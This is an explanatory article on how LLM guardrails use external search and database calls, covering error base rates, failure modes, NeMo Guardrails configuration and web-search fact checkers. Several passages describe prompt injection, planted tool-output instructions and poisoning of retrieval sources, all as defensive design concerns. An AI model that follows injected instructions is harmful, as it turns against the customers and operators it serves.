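# External search and database calls in LLM guardrails

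## What a guardrail is and where an external call fits

A guardrail is a check that developers put around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most customer-service chatbots. It inspects what a user sends to the model, what the model writes back, or an action the model proposes, and then passes, blocks or changes it. Developers usually also train the model itself to behave well. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) points out that such training modifies the model and is costly to redo after release. A company can replace a guardrail without changing the model.

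Many guardrails check only the text they are given. Others make external calls, which are requests sent during the check to an outside service or data store, such as a search engine or a database of orders. An external call can tie a verdict to evidence that a person can inspect afterwards, which engineers call grounding. It also makes the verdict depend on something the guardrail's operator may not control.

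### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop: "My kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?" The shop's chatbot can search the help pages and issue refunds.

The message first goes through an input check, where a classifier looks for abuse, attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, and personal data that the guardrail should mask. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails package, a "preflight" check finishes before the model receives the message, so it can remove a card number. An "input" check runs at the same time as the model, which avoids a delay but is too late to keep the card number from the model.

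The chatbot then fetches the returns policy, and perhaps some notes on the kettle, and gives them to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retrieval check filters the fetched documents, mainly to guard against prompt injection, which is text that the model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. A customer can type such text directly, but it can also be in a product review or web page that the system fetches, in which case the customer may have had no part in it.

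Now the model drafts a reply and proposes to refund 39 euros. A model that acts through tools is an agent, and injection does more damage to an agent than to a chatbot that only replies with text. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes how instructions planted in a tool's output can redirect an agent toward an attacker's goal. So before any money moves, an action check determines whether this chatbot may issue refunds and whether the amount matches what the customer paid.

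Finally, an output check inspects the reply. If the draft promises refunds within 60 days but the policy allows 30, this check is the last chance to catch the error. Besides blocking, Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* lets a check redact the text, make the model try again, or hold a tool call until someone approves it.

Vendors divide the route a little differently. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* adds a check on the flow of the conversation and notes that input and output checks are the most common. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four checkpoints, including separate ones for the tool call and the tool's response. A company may leave out a checkpoint without noticing. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence controls only on the user's input and the final output, so no control scans its tool calls or their results for violence.

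### What a self-contained guard model cannot settle

The verdict often comes from a guard model, a language model or classifier dedicated to this job. CoLaGuard, built by Sai and colleagues, is a self-contained example. It receives an instruction, the user's prompt and the main model's response, and returns one safety label for the prompt and one for the response. Everything else it relies on comes from training, mainly on 127,000 examples that include written reasoning for each label.

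A guardrail can detect much harmful content using only the text and what it learned in training. On five tests of harmful prompts, the larger CoLaGuard model has F1 scores between 73 and 94 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags. But recognising harmful language doesn't help a guardrail check whether order 4417 exists, whether the shop has already refunded it, or whether the returns policy changed on Monday, because those facts are in neither the text nor the training data.

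Simple rules can also work without an external call. Flowable, which makes business-automation software, runs length limits and blocklists inside its own process. These are its cheapest and fastest guardrails, and it treats guardrails that call an external service as a separate category.

An external call made only to help the main model answer differs from one that informs a guardrail's verdict. In *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), for example, WolframAlpha answers maths questions and the model words the reply, so no verdict depends on the call.

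### Five purposes of a call

The most obvious purpose of an external call is to fetch evidence for a claim. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail system at IBM with a factuality check that does this. The check joins the user's prompt and the model's response into one query, retrieves the most relevant passage from an outside collection of texts, and has a small model compare the response with the passage. The result is a yes or a no. DeLuca and colleagues tested the check with 20 questions about each of 100 large companies, such as who the current chief executive is, using answers from Wikipedia. It was right 87.5% of the time. The method assumes that the collection contains the correct answer, which is a safer assumption for questions about chief executives than for whatever customers may ask. Other systems search the web instead.

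A guardrail may also fetch similar labelled examples or policy text to give the guard model a standard for judging a message. Given "I could murder whoever packed this kettle," for example, it can look up the most similar messages that human moderators have already judged, or the paragraph on threats in the shop's policy, and pass these to the guard model with the message. The shop can then change future verdicts by editing the stored examples or policy text, without retraining the model.

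Sometimes the guardrail only needs to check whether an item is on a list. If the chatbot's reply contains a link, the guardrail can look up its address in an allowlist, a list of items that the operator permits without further checking. OpenAI's check of links against a web index is similar but much larger in scale. The lookup gives a clear yes or no, but it only establishes that a site is listed, and a listed site can still become unsafe.

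The refund check depends on the current state of a record. The guardrail queries the order database for what the customer paid and whether a refund has already gone out. Even an accurate result can become outdated if the record changes between the check and the payment.

Lastly, a guardrail can call another provider's classifier. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation guardrail* describes a wrapper around OpenAI's moderation service, which returns a flag and a score for each category of harm. The wrapper rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if the highest score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. A sample threat of violence scores about 0.95. This kind of call usually adds a second assessment of the same text rather than new facts about the world, and two classifiers with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

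### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A guardrail can make two kinds of errors: false positives, where it blocks something acceptable, and false negatives, where it passes something it should have blocked. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the guardrail blocks. A low rate does not mean that most blocks are correct, though people often read it that way.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, as input filters on medical questions. Both blocked over 98% of harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless ones and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, with both models assumed to block 98% of the harmful ones.

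| | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 980 | 980 |
| Harmful messages passed (false negatives) | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptable messages blocked (false positives) | 6,336 | 1,287 |
| Acceptable messages passed | 92,664 | 97,713 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 13% | 43% |

Even ShieldGemma, with a false positive rate that sounds excellent, is wrong in more than half of its blocks. There are 99 acceptable messages for every harmful one, so a small slice of the acceptable pile outweighs nearly all of the harmful pile. In general, if *s* is the share of traffic that is harmful, *c* the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

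share of blocks that are correct = *s·c* / (*s·c* + (1 − *s*)·*f*).

With *s* at 1% and *c* at 98%, correct blocks outnumber mistaken ones only once *f* drops below about 1%.

The 1% is an assumption, and it is too high for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the mental-health conversations that trigger safety concerns as "extremely rare". If one message in a thousand is harmful, ShieldGemma's 43% falls to 7%.

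DeLuca and colleagues saw the same thing with real data. On their test set, their self-harm detector had a false positive rate of 2.00%, and 96% of its flags were correct. They then ran it on material that volunteers had submitted to an open-source project. It missed no self-harm content there, and its false positive rate on background passages fell to 0.24%, but only 37.5% of its flags were correct because self-harm content was so rare.

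This is often hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. In eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. When they recalculated for a 2% attack rate, one of their own detectors, respectable by the usual measure, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The result also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. About 12% of the alerts would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and about 4% if all of them were difficult cases.

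A false positive rate below 1% on live text seems hard to reach. In *PGuard* (2026), the variants of one recent guard model intercept on average 3.69% to 5.05% of real, benign text queries. Accuracy figures can also mislead. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), on a customer-service agent much like the shop's, reports that its input guardrails detect prompt injection and hate speech with over 98% accuracy, but if 1% of messages were harmful, a check that never blocked anything would be 99% accurate.

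To estimate the error rates, someone has to judge a sample of cases independently, and the sample should resemble real traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of a production system, points out that a block rate does not estimate either error. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns against treating results from a deliberately difficult test set as production rates, and that warning also applies to the medical figures in the table.

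Making a guardrail stricter by moving its threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Retraining can run into the same trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of added training data and one change of training objective, during which catching more disguised harmful requests repeatedly meant blocking more disguised harmless ones, and blocking fewer harmless ones meant missing more harmful ones. This trade-off is the best argument for an external call, because a relevant new fact, such as the order record, can reduce both errors.

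### Four questions to ask of any call

Whether it does so depends on the source and on the connection to it. Four questions bring out most of what can go wrong:

1. Who can write to the source?
2. What information leaves with the request?
3. What form does the answer take?
4. What happens when no answer comes?

Write access matters because of poisoning, the placing of false or hostile entries in a source that a system will later consult. Almost anyone can publish a web page, while far fewer people can edit the shop's order database, though a customer may have written the delivery notes in it. The usual remedies are to restrict who can add entries, record where each one came from, and review new ones before the guardrail relies on them.

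An external guardrail call can send much more data than the check needs. In the *Generic Guardrail API* of LiteLLM, gateway software that sits between applications and model providers, the gateway extracts the text and images from a request and sends them, with metadata, to the external guardrail. One of the services in LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* receives prompts, responses, attached files, tool calls and tool results. A classifier may need most of that data, but a service that looks up a single link needs only the link, so the gateway doesn't have to send the customer's address.

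The form of an external call's answer determines how much information the guard model gets and how much harm the answer can do. LiteLLM expects one of three verdicts: BLOCKED, NONE or GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED, which means the content was changed. A bare BLOCKED or NONE has no room for a hidden instruction, but it also gives no reasons. A person can inspect a retrieved passage, but an attacker can use the passage to carry a prompt injection aimed at the guard model.

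An external call may never return. A guardrail fails open if it lets content through when it cannot complete a check, and fails closed if it blocks the content. OpenAI's package fails open by default: if a guardrail cannot run, the system continues as though the check had found nothing. OpenAI labels this "Fail-Safe", which readers could easily mistake for failing closed. A stricter setting raises an error instead. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, a request fails closed if the guard model does not respond and the operator has set any hazard category to "block". With a category set to "flag", the request proceeds unevaluated. Fiddler, which sells monitoring for AI systems, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. By default, its guardrail blocks content when the service is unreachable and passes it when the service responds but an internal check times out.

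The right choice depends on what is being checked. Failing closed means that an outage at a supplier also becomes an outage at the shop. Failing open removes the check during an outage, which an attacker may be able to cause. The shop could sensibly fail open when checking for rude language and fail closed when checking the 39 euros.

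## NeMo Guardrails and the services it calls

The shop could build all of these checks with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit. It runs between the customer and the model, and every message passes through it in both directions. NVIDIA calls each guardrail a "rail". Developers write rails in Python and Colang, a small language that NVIDIA designed to read partly like English. The 2023 paper *NeMo Guardrails* recommends using the toolkit to supplement the model's own safety training, not replace it.

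### From the configuration file to the verdict

Suppose a customer types 4471 instead of 4417, and the chatbot starts discussing a stranger's order. The shop can prevent this with an output check that looks up who placed the order. A simplified version, with the action in pseudocode, looks like this:

```
Configuration file
    output checks: check order owner

Flow "check order owner"
    $allowed = execute order_belongs_to_customer
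    if not $allowed
        bot refuse to respond
        stop

Action "order_belongs_to_customer"
    find the order number in the draft reply
    if there is none, return True
    look up the order in the order database, waiting at most 1 second
    if no answer arrives, return False
    return True if the signed-in customer placed the order, otherwise False
```

The configuration file lists the flow under the output checks, so the toolkit runs it on every draft reply. The flow's `execute` line starts the action, a Python function that makes the external call. It can call a database, a search engine or anything else the shop's server can reach. The function returns True or False, and the flow stores the result as `$allowed`. If the result is False, the customer gets a standard refusal and `stop` ends the processing. Otherwise the toolkit runs the next check on the list, or sends the reply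 if none are left.

The developer decides what it means for an action to return True, and it is easy to get this backwards. NVIDIA's *Configuring Custom Actions* has one sample action that returns True when a message complies with the policy, and another that returns True when it finds a forbidden term. If a flow written for the first action were used with the second, it would let through the messages the second is meant to stop. An action can also return more than two values. Red Hat includes the toolkit in its OpenShift AI platform, and its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* gives an example in which an action counts the words in a message. The flow refuses messages of more than 100 words but only comments on those of 81 to 100 words.

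The order check runs on every reply, but a developer can also tie a flow to one kind of question. The toolkit searches a vector database for the example messages closest in meaning to the customer's. It gives these to a language model, which labels the new message with a short phrase such as "ask about refund". Any flow that starts with that label then runs. In the 2023 paper's test on 77 kinds of banking question, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 chose the right label 77% of the time when the database held all the available examples, but only 50% when it held one example of each kind. If the label is wrong, any check in the flow that should have run may be skipped.

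### Checking a reply against retrieved passages

The built-in fact check in NeMo Guardrails runs only if a flow has first set the variable `$check_facts` to True, according to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*. A developer can therefore check answers about refunds, for example, and skip small talk.

When a customer asks about refunds, the toolkit fetches passages from the shop's knowledge base and the main model drafts a reply from them. The check then gives a language model the passages as evidence and the reply as a hypothesis. It instructs the model to judge, without outside knowledge, whether the evidence supports the hypothesis and to answer yes or no. The action converts the answer into a score between 0 and 1, and the flow refuses any reply that scores below 0.5. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days and the draft promises 60, the model should answer no.

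IBM's factuality check searches for new evidence, while this check reuses the passages already given to the main model. This means it can catch a reply that departs from those passages, but not an error in them. If the shop changed its policy on Monday and the knowledge base still holds last week's version, a reply that repeats the old policy passes the check.

The shop can use AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to judge consistency, instead of prompting a general model. AlignScore gives a high score when the passage contains everything in the answer and the answer doesn't contradict the passage. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* compares the two methods on 100 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of questions with passages and answers. Each question appears once with its correct answer and once with a synthetic wrong one.

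| Model | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 92% | 69% | 80.5% | 189 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 89% | 82.5% | 435 ms |
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 93% | 81.5% | 272 ms |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92% | 93% | 92.5% | 705 ms |
| AlignScore, base | 81% | 88% | 84.5% | 23 ms |
| AlignScore, large | 87% | 90% | 88.5% | 46 ms |

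Models with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct passed 31 of the 100 wrong answers, while text-davinci-003 rejected 30 of the 100 correct ones. Because the test had only 200 answers, each overall score has a margin of error of roughly four to six points, so Gemini's lead over the larger AlignScore model could be due to chance. NVIDIA ran these tests in November 2023 and March 2024, and a current language model would probably do better.

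The AlignScore figures also come from a stricter threshold than the one NVIDIA ships. In the test, NVIDIA counted an answer as supported if it scored at least 0.7, the threshold with the best average accuracy. According to NVIDIA's reference page *nemoguardrails.library.factchecking.align_score.actions*, the shipped code blocks only answers that score below 0.5. The lower threshold should block fewer correct answers but also miss more wrong ones.

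Half of the answers in the test were wrong, which is far more than a shop should expect. If 50 out of 1,000 replies were unsupported, the larger AlignScore model would, at its tested rates, catch 45 of them and also block about 124 sound replies, so only 27% of its blocks would be correct. If mistaken labels meant that the flow recognised only eight out of ten relevant questions, the check would catch about 36 unsupported replies instead of 45. The developer can avoid this loss by setting `$check_facts` in a flow that matches every message, but this would lead to more checks and more mistaken blocks.

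The toolkit has a hallucination check for questions with no documents to consult. It generates two more answers from the same model by default, then asks a model whether they agree with the first. NVIDIA tested it on questions with a false premise, such as what the capital of the moon is. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone recognised 65% of them as unanswerable, and adding the check raised this to 90%. The check doesn't compare answers with any outside source, so a mistake repeated in all three answers will pass.

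### Outside classifiers and search engines

Besides these checks, the toolkit has ready-made connections to many other companies' services. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* separates checks that prompt a language model, NVIDIA's own safety models, open models and libraries, and third-party services. Most of the third-party services do one of four jobs:

- Moderation services, such as ActiveFence and Google Cloud's text moderation, look for harmful content.
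- Security products from companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Zscaler inspect prompts and replies.
- Private AI detects or masks personal data.
- Cleanlab and AutoAlign, among others, score whether an answer is trustworthy or whether documents support it.

Adding a service usually takes a few lines in the configuration file and an API key from the provider. The guardrail has to hold that key, so an attacker who breaks into the guardrail can steal the key.

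A dedicated classifier can behave very differently from a general model prompted to moderate. NVIDIA compared Llama Guard, which the operator can host itself, with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct given a detailed prompt. On ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 user messages of which 7.2% are harmful, the prompted model caught 85% of the harmful messages, but only 16% of the messages it blocked were harmful. For Llama Guard, 67% of blocked messages were harmful, but it missed more than half of the harmful messages in the set. Which is the better guardrail depends on how much harm a missed message would do, and that is usually less for a shop's chatbot than for a service aimed at children.

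The toolkit also has ready-made actions that search Google, Bing and Wikipedia, and others for WolframAlpha, weather data and web scraping. According to NVIDIA's *Built-in Actions Reference*, these actions are available only when the operator sets the environment variable `NEMO_GUARDRAILS_DEMO_ACTIONS`. The name suggests that NVIDIA intends them for demonstrations. In NVIDIA's sample flow, a user asks about current events, the action sends the query to Google, and the chatbot presents the results. As with WolframAlpha, the results don't determine whether a reply goes out. If the shop wants them to, its developer has to write the code that compares the reply with the results.

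### The faster engine leaves out retrieval

The toolkit has two engines, the programs that run the checks. LLMRails, the full version, runs everything described so far. IORails is newer and saves time by calling built-in checks without running Colang. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, IORails has no knowledge base and doesn't run retrieval checks or custom actions.

The order check above and both versions of the fact check therefore need LLMRails. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 output checks. IORails cannot run seven of them, six of which compare the reply with retrieved passages. Most of the third-party moderation and security services work with either engine. A shop that chooses IORails can still use an outside service to check whether a reply is offensive, but it cannot use the built-in checks that compare the reply with the shop's returns policy.

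By default, the toolkit chooses the engine. If a configuration contains a single feature that IORails doesn't support, the toolkit normally moves the whole configuration to LLMRails and logs the reason. One custom action can therefore slow down unrelated checks. NVIDIA's comparison of the engines gives no timings, so the size of the slowdown is unclear. The gap in features has narrowed. According to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, IORails supported only four built-in flows, and anything else raised an error.

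In one case, the toolkit stops with an error instead of switching engines. Only IORails can run checks configured for an individual tool, such as a rule about the arguments of a refund call, so if the same configuration also needs retrieval or a custom action, neither engine can run all of it. Our shop wants a rule for its refund tool and a fact check for its returns policy, so it would have to split them between two configurations or write one of the checks itself.

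### Delay and availability

Suppose three outside services check each message and take 120, 200 and 450 milliseconds. Running them in sequence adds 770 milliseconds, while running them in parallel adds only 450, the time of the slowest. Even with parallel checks, the customer has to wait if any one service is slow. If each service takes more than a second on 1% of calls, and these delays are independent, about 3% of messages will wait more than a second.

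NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running checks in parallel when they call outside services or don't depend on each other. It warns against doing so when an input check changes the text, because another check may read the message before the change is complete. IORails avoids this by running all checks in sequence if any of them rewrites text.

IORails can also start the main model while the input checks are still running, and discard the reply if a check blocks the message. In the example in NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, 2% of requests are unsafe. For the other 98%, the checks run during the time the model needs anyway. The operator still pays to generate the 2% of replies that are discarded. This works only if the application waits for the complete reply instead of displaying it word by word. Like OpenAI's parallel input checks, it is also unsuitable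 for masking personal data.

Connecting to a separate service can take longer than the check itself. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* reports about 45 milliseconds when the model is loaded in the toolkit's own memory and about 220 when it runs as a separate web service. At 220 milliseconds, AlignScore is slower than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was in the accuracy test, although NVIDIA describes it as much faster than prompting a language model. The dialogue system adds further delay because a language model labels the message, then chooses the next step, then writes the reply. In 2023 this took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary reply. The toolkit now has a setting that combines the steps in a single call, though this may lower quality.

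Every service that must answer also reduces availability. If each of *n* services is available a fraction *a* of the time and they fail independently, then

share of time when all of them are available = *aⁿ*.

If three services are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are up about 99.7% of the time (0.999³). Over a 30-day month, at least one is down for about 2 hours and 10 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for a single service. Running the checks in parallel doesn't reduce this downtime, because the guardrail still needs all three answers. Services that share a cloud provider may fail together, which reduces total downtime but means the shop loses all its checks at once.

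Adding a substitute service helps much more. If two independent services are each available 99.9% of the time and either can do the job, both are down at once only one millionth of the time. But two companies may then receive the shop's customer messages.

### When a service does not answer

A slow service can cause as much trouble as one that is down, so a call needs a timeout, the longest the guardrail will wait. The order check above waits up to one second. A very short timeout makes slow but valid answers count as failures, while a long one keeps customers waiting during an outage. Retrying may fix a chance failure, but it can double the wait.

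After the timeout, the guardrail has to either answer the message without the missing check (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). With three services at 99.7% combined availability, about 300 out of 100,000 messages will arrive while at least one service is down. A guardrail that fails closed will refuse all 300, though most of them are harmless.

NeMo generally fails closed when a check breaks. NVIDIA says that if an action raises an error, IORails blocks the content and returns an internal-error message. LLMRails also returns an internal-error response for ordinary failures. But some errors, including failed calls to a language model on LLMRails, go back to the application calling the toolkit. If that application catches the error and sends the message to the main model anyway, the shop's guardrail fails open despite NVIDIA's default. The developer also decides whether a custom action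 fails open or closed. Changing one False to True in the pseudocode would let replies through whenever the order database is down.

OpenAI's guardrails package, by contrast, fails open by default. Flowable lets the developer choose a response for each guardrail, such as raising an error, logging a warning and continuing, or discarding the model's output. A company that moves its checks from one product to another should simulate an outage before going live.

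A failure in the fact check can also look like a verdict on the reply. By default, the prompted fact check limits the model to 1,024 tokens, the pieces of text that it reads and writes. A model that reasons at length may use them all before it answers yes or no. NeMo Guardrails then returns a score of 0 and blocks the reply, just as it would if the passages contradicted it. Unless the shop records these cases separately, it may conclude that its chatbot invents facts when the real problem is the token limit.

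Storing a verdict and reusing it when the same text comes back, known as caching, can reduce both delay and dependence on a service. NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure* describes a cache mainly for content-safety models, which is off by default and has a default capacity of 50,000 entries. A cached verdict on "Where is my parcel?" should remain usable until the guard model or the policy changes. Caching the answer to "Has the shop refunded order 4417?" is much riskier, because a stored "no" becomes wrong once the shop pays the refund.

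### What customer text reaches a provider

A moderation service receives the customer's message, the chatbot's reply, or both. A groundedness service also needs documents to check the text against. AutoAlign's check, for example, takes the text and a list of documents, according to NVIDIA's code reference. If the shop's knowledge base contains internal notes on when staff may make exceptions, the guardrail can send those notes to the outside service along with the reply.

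NVIDIA's sample search flows pass on the user's query without removing personal details. A customer might write, "I'm Anna Berg and I burned my hand on the kettle from order 4417. Is there a recall?" The search company could then receive her name and her injury when it needs only the kettle's model number and the word "recall". A custom action can build the shorter query, which also keeps the order number out of the search company's logs and will probably improve the results.

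If the provider needs the whole message, the shop can mask personal data first. The toolkit works with Presidio and GLiNER, which find details such as names and email addresses. In one NVIDIA example, a first name becomes [FIRST_NAME]. Masking can cover the customer's message, the retrieved passages and the reply. It would remove Anna Berg's name if the detector recognised it, but the mention of her injury would remain, and so would the order number unless the developer added a rule for it. The order lookup needs that number, so the shop can't mask everything.

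Masking has to finish before any outside check starts. IORails runs checks that rewrite text before checks that evaluate it. LLMRails allows masking to run in parallel with other checks, in which case an outside service may receive the original message. If the masking tool itself runs on another company's servers, that company receives the original regardless of the order.

Detecting personal data and blocking the message is simpler but makes for poor customer service. In Red Hat's demonstration, the guardrail blocks the message "My name is John Smith."

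That demonstration does show how to keep the text inside the operator's own deployment, because its detectors run there and call no outside service. A sample configuration from NVIDIA does the same with two larger models, running Llama Guard and AlignScore on the operator's machine. If the main model runs on a provider's servers, though, the conversation still goes to that provider, and local guardrails only reduce the number of companies that see it.

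Local hosting also needs suitable hardware. In NVIDIA's tests, its rule-based check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, took an average of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 2,057 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A small business without graphics processors may have to choose between a two-second delay and sending its customers' messages to another company.

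## Checking claims against web search

The fact check in NeMo Guardrails can only use passages that the shop has. Customers also ask about things that no shop document covers, such as whether a manufacturer has recalled a kettle, and a guardrail can search the web for those answers. A widely used method is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind introduced in the 2024 paper *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE scores finished answers for research, so it isn't itself a guardrail, but several later checkers build on its steps, and a live guardrail could follow them too.

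### One reply, claim by claim

Suppose a customer asks, "Is there a recall on the K20 kettle, and what should I do with mine?" The chatbot drafts this reply: "Yes, the maker recalled the K20 in March because its handle can come loose. It also makes toasters, and it will refund anyone who returns the kettle."

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe what SAFE does with such a text:

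1. A language model splits the reply into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone. "It also makes toasters" becomes "The maker of the K20 kettle makes toasters."
3. It drops statements that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining statement, it writes a Google query and collects the results, five times by default.
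5. It decides whether the results support the statement.

The outcome for the kettle might look like this:

| Claim after rewriting | What the searches find | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The maker of the K20 recalled it in March. | A safety regulator's notice from March | Supported |
| The maker recalled the K20 because its handle can come loose. | The same notice, which gives a leaking base as the reason | Not supported |
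| The maker of the K20 makes toasters. | No search | Irrelevant |
| The maker of the K20 will refund anyone who returns it. | Nothing about refunds | Not supported |

One of the three relevant claims has support, so the reply scores 33%. The wrong reason for the recall and the refund offer get the same label, although the notice contradicts the reason and the searches found nothing on the refund. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which uses a modified SAFE, has the same three labels. A guardrail would do better to separate contradicted claims from those the searches found nothing on, because the chatbot should correct the reason for the recall, while the refund offer may be true.

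If each step needs one model call per claim, checking the four claims in this short reply takes 26 model calls after the split, 15 of them to write search queries, plus 15 searches.

The relevance filter is also a poor fit for a guardrail. If the maker doesn't sell toasters, SAFE would drop the false statement without checking it, and the customer would still read it. Zhao and colleagues removed the filter from their own checker. They saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' answers, and they cite earlier research in which the filter wrongly removed relevant facts.

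### How often SAFE agrees with people

DeepMind compared SAFE's labels with existing human ratings of 16,011 facts. According to The Decoder, the two agreed on 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, a closer look found SAFE right in 76 cases and the human raters in 19.

If SAFE and the human raters were correct whenever they agreed, these figures would make SAFE right about 93% of the time and the raters about 77%. Both numbers are upper limits, since SAFE and a rater can make the same mistake. In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects to the paper's word "superhuman", which he says may only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The comparison doesn't show how SAFE would do against a professional fact-checker.

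Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller test with 786 facts from generated biographies. Three annotators judged the facts using the whole internet, and their majority vote counted as correct. SAFE's verdicts matched this vote on 84% of the facts.

The Decoder reports that SAFE costs $0.19 per answer, against $4 for human raters. In the test by Zhao and colleagues it cost $0.49, perhaps because the answers were longer or the model more expensive. Either amount is small for a research project, but a shop that checked 10,000 replies a day would pay $1,900 to $4,900 daily.

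### What changes when a customer is waiting

DeepMind used SAFE to compare 13 language models on LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics. Speed mattered little because no user was waiting for the answers. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took almost 29 minutes per answer when it processed the claims one after another.

A live system can check all the claims at the same time, but it must run the five searches for each claim one after another, because SAFE bases each new query on the earlier results. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) report that SAFE took 4.25 hours to check 559 separate claims with a small model, GPT-4o mini, or about 27 seconds per claim. The shop's customer would therefore wait about half a minute even if the system checked all the claims in parallel. The chatbot also couldn't display its reply word by word, and the search company would receive queries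 about each claim.

Mistakes also matter more. In a comparison of 13 models, a wrong label on one claim barely moves the average. In a live check, it can block a good reply. If a checker recognises a share *r* of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, then

share of fully correct replies that pass without a flag = *rⁿ*,

where *n* is the number of claims in the reply. Xie and colleagues tested SAFE with GPT-4o on three sets of claims, and at best it recognised 90% of the true ones. At that rate, 66% of correct replies with four claims would pass without a flag, but only 9% of those with 23 claims would. A guardrail that blocks a reply whenever one claim lacks support would be useless for long replies.

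The shop could instead remove the unsupported claim, or check only claims that could cause harm, such as those about recalls. Shorter replies would also help, because they contain fewer claims and those claims are slightly more reliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the facts had support in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones.

### Checkers that search less

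Most work since SAFE has tried to reduce the number of searches and model calls. BAFE, a checker built by Zhao and colleagues, first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. It searches Google only if the page doesn't support the claim, and then only once. BAFE agreed with the annotators more often than SAFE did. Zhao and colleagues say this is because a Wikipedia page gives context that short search snippets lack, and because many of SAFE's five searches return the same results.

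*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on VeriScore, a method related to SAFE. VeriScore ignores opinions and advice and searches once per claim, so an average answer, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, needs about 60 model calls and searches. VeriFastScore instead searches for each sentence, then gives the whole answer and all the results to one small model trained to list and label every claim in a single call.

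VeriFastScore's scores for whole answers correlate well with VeriScore's (0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the two differ much more on single claims. VeriFastScore gave 66% of the claims the same label as VeriScore and about 18% a different one, and it missed most of the rest. That may be good enough for ranking models, but a guardrail has to classify the individual claims a customer is about to read.

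FIRE, the checker by Xie and colleagues, lets the model decide whether to search. The model reads the claim and either gives a verdict or writes a search query, and it repeats this step until it is confident or reaches a limit. Based on the search costs Xie and colleagues report, FIRE with GPT-4o mini searched about once for every three claims, while SAFE searched five times per claim.

| Checker | Searches | Time | Accuracy |
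|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 5 per claim | 28.7 min per answer | 84% agreement with annotators |
| BAFE | At most 1 per claim | 7.2 min per answer | 89% agreement with annotators |
| VeriScore | 1 per claim | About 100 s per answer | Reference for VeriFastScore |
| VeriFastScore | 1 per sentence | 6.6 times faster than VeriScore | Same label as VeriScore on 66% of claims |
| FIRE | About 1 per 3 claims | About 8 s per claim | Similar to SAFE overall |

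The times are only roughly comparable, because the answers differed in length and the researchers used different models.

FIRE's overall accuracy does not show how many false claims it misses, which matters for a guardrail. On one of the three test sets, FIRE with GPT-4o mini caught 59% of the false claims, while SAFE caught 79%. Without searching, FIRE caught 48%. A model that relies on what it learned in training does well on common knowledge, but it can be confidently wrong about a product recall announced later. Xie and colleagues tried forcing at least one search per claim. On their development data, this caught slightly more false claims (78% instead of 74%) but recognised fewer true ones (81% instead of 84%), and it nearly doubled the cost of searching. The shop could force a search only for claims about recent events.

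*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) makes a stronger case for searching at all. Its checker judges a complete answer to a question. In each round, a model writes a query, summarises up to three results and notes what is still missing. It gives a verdict after the last round. Three rounds take three searches and ten model calls.

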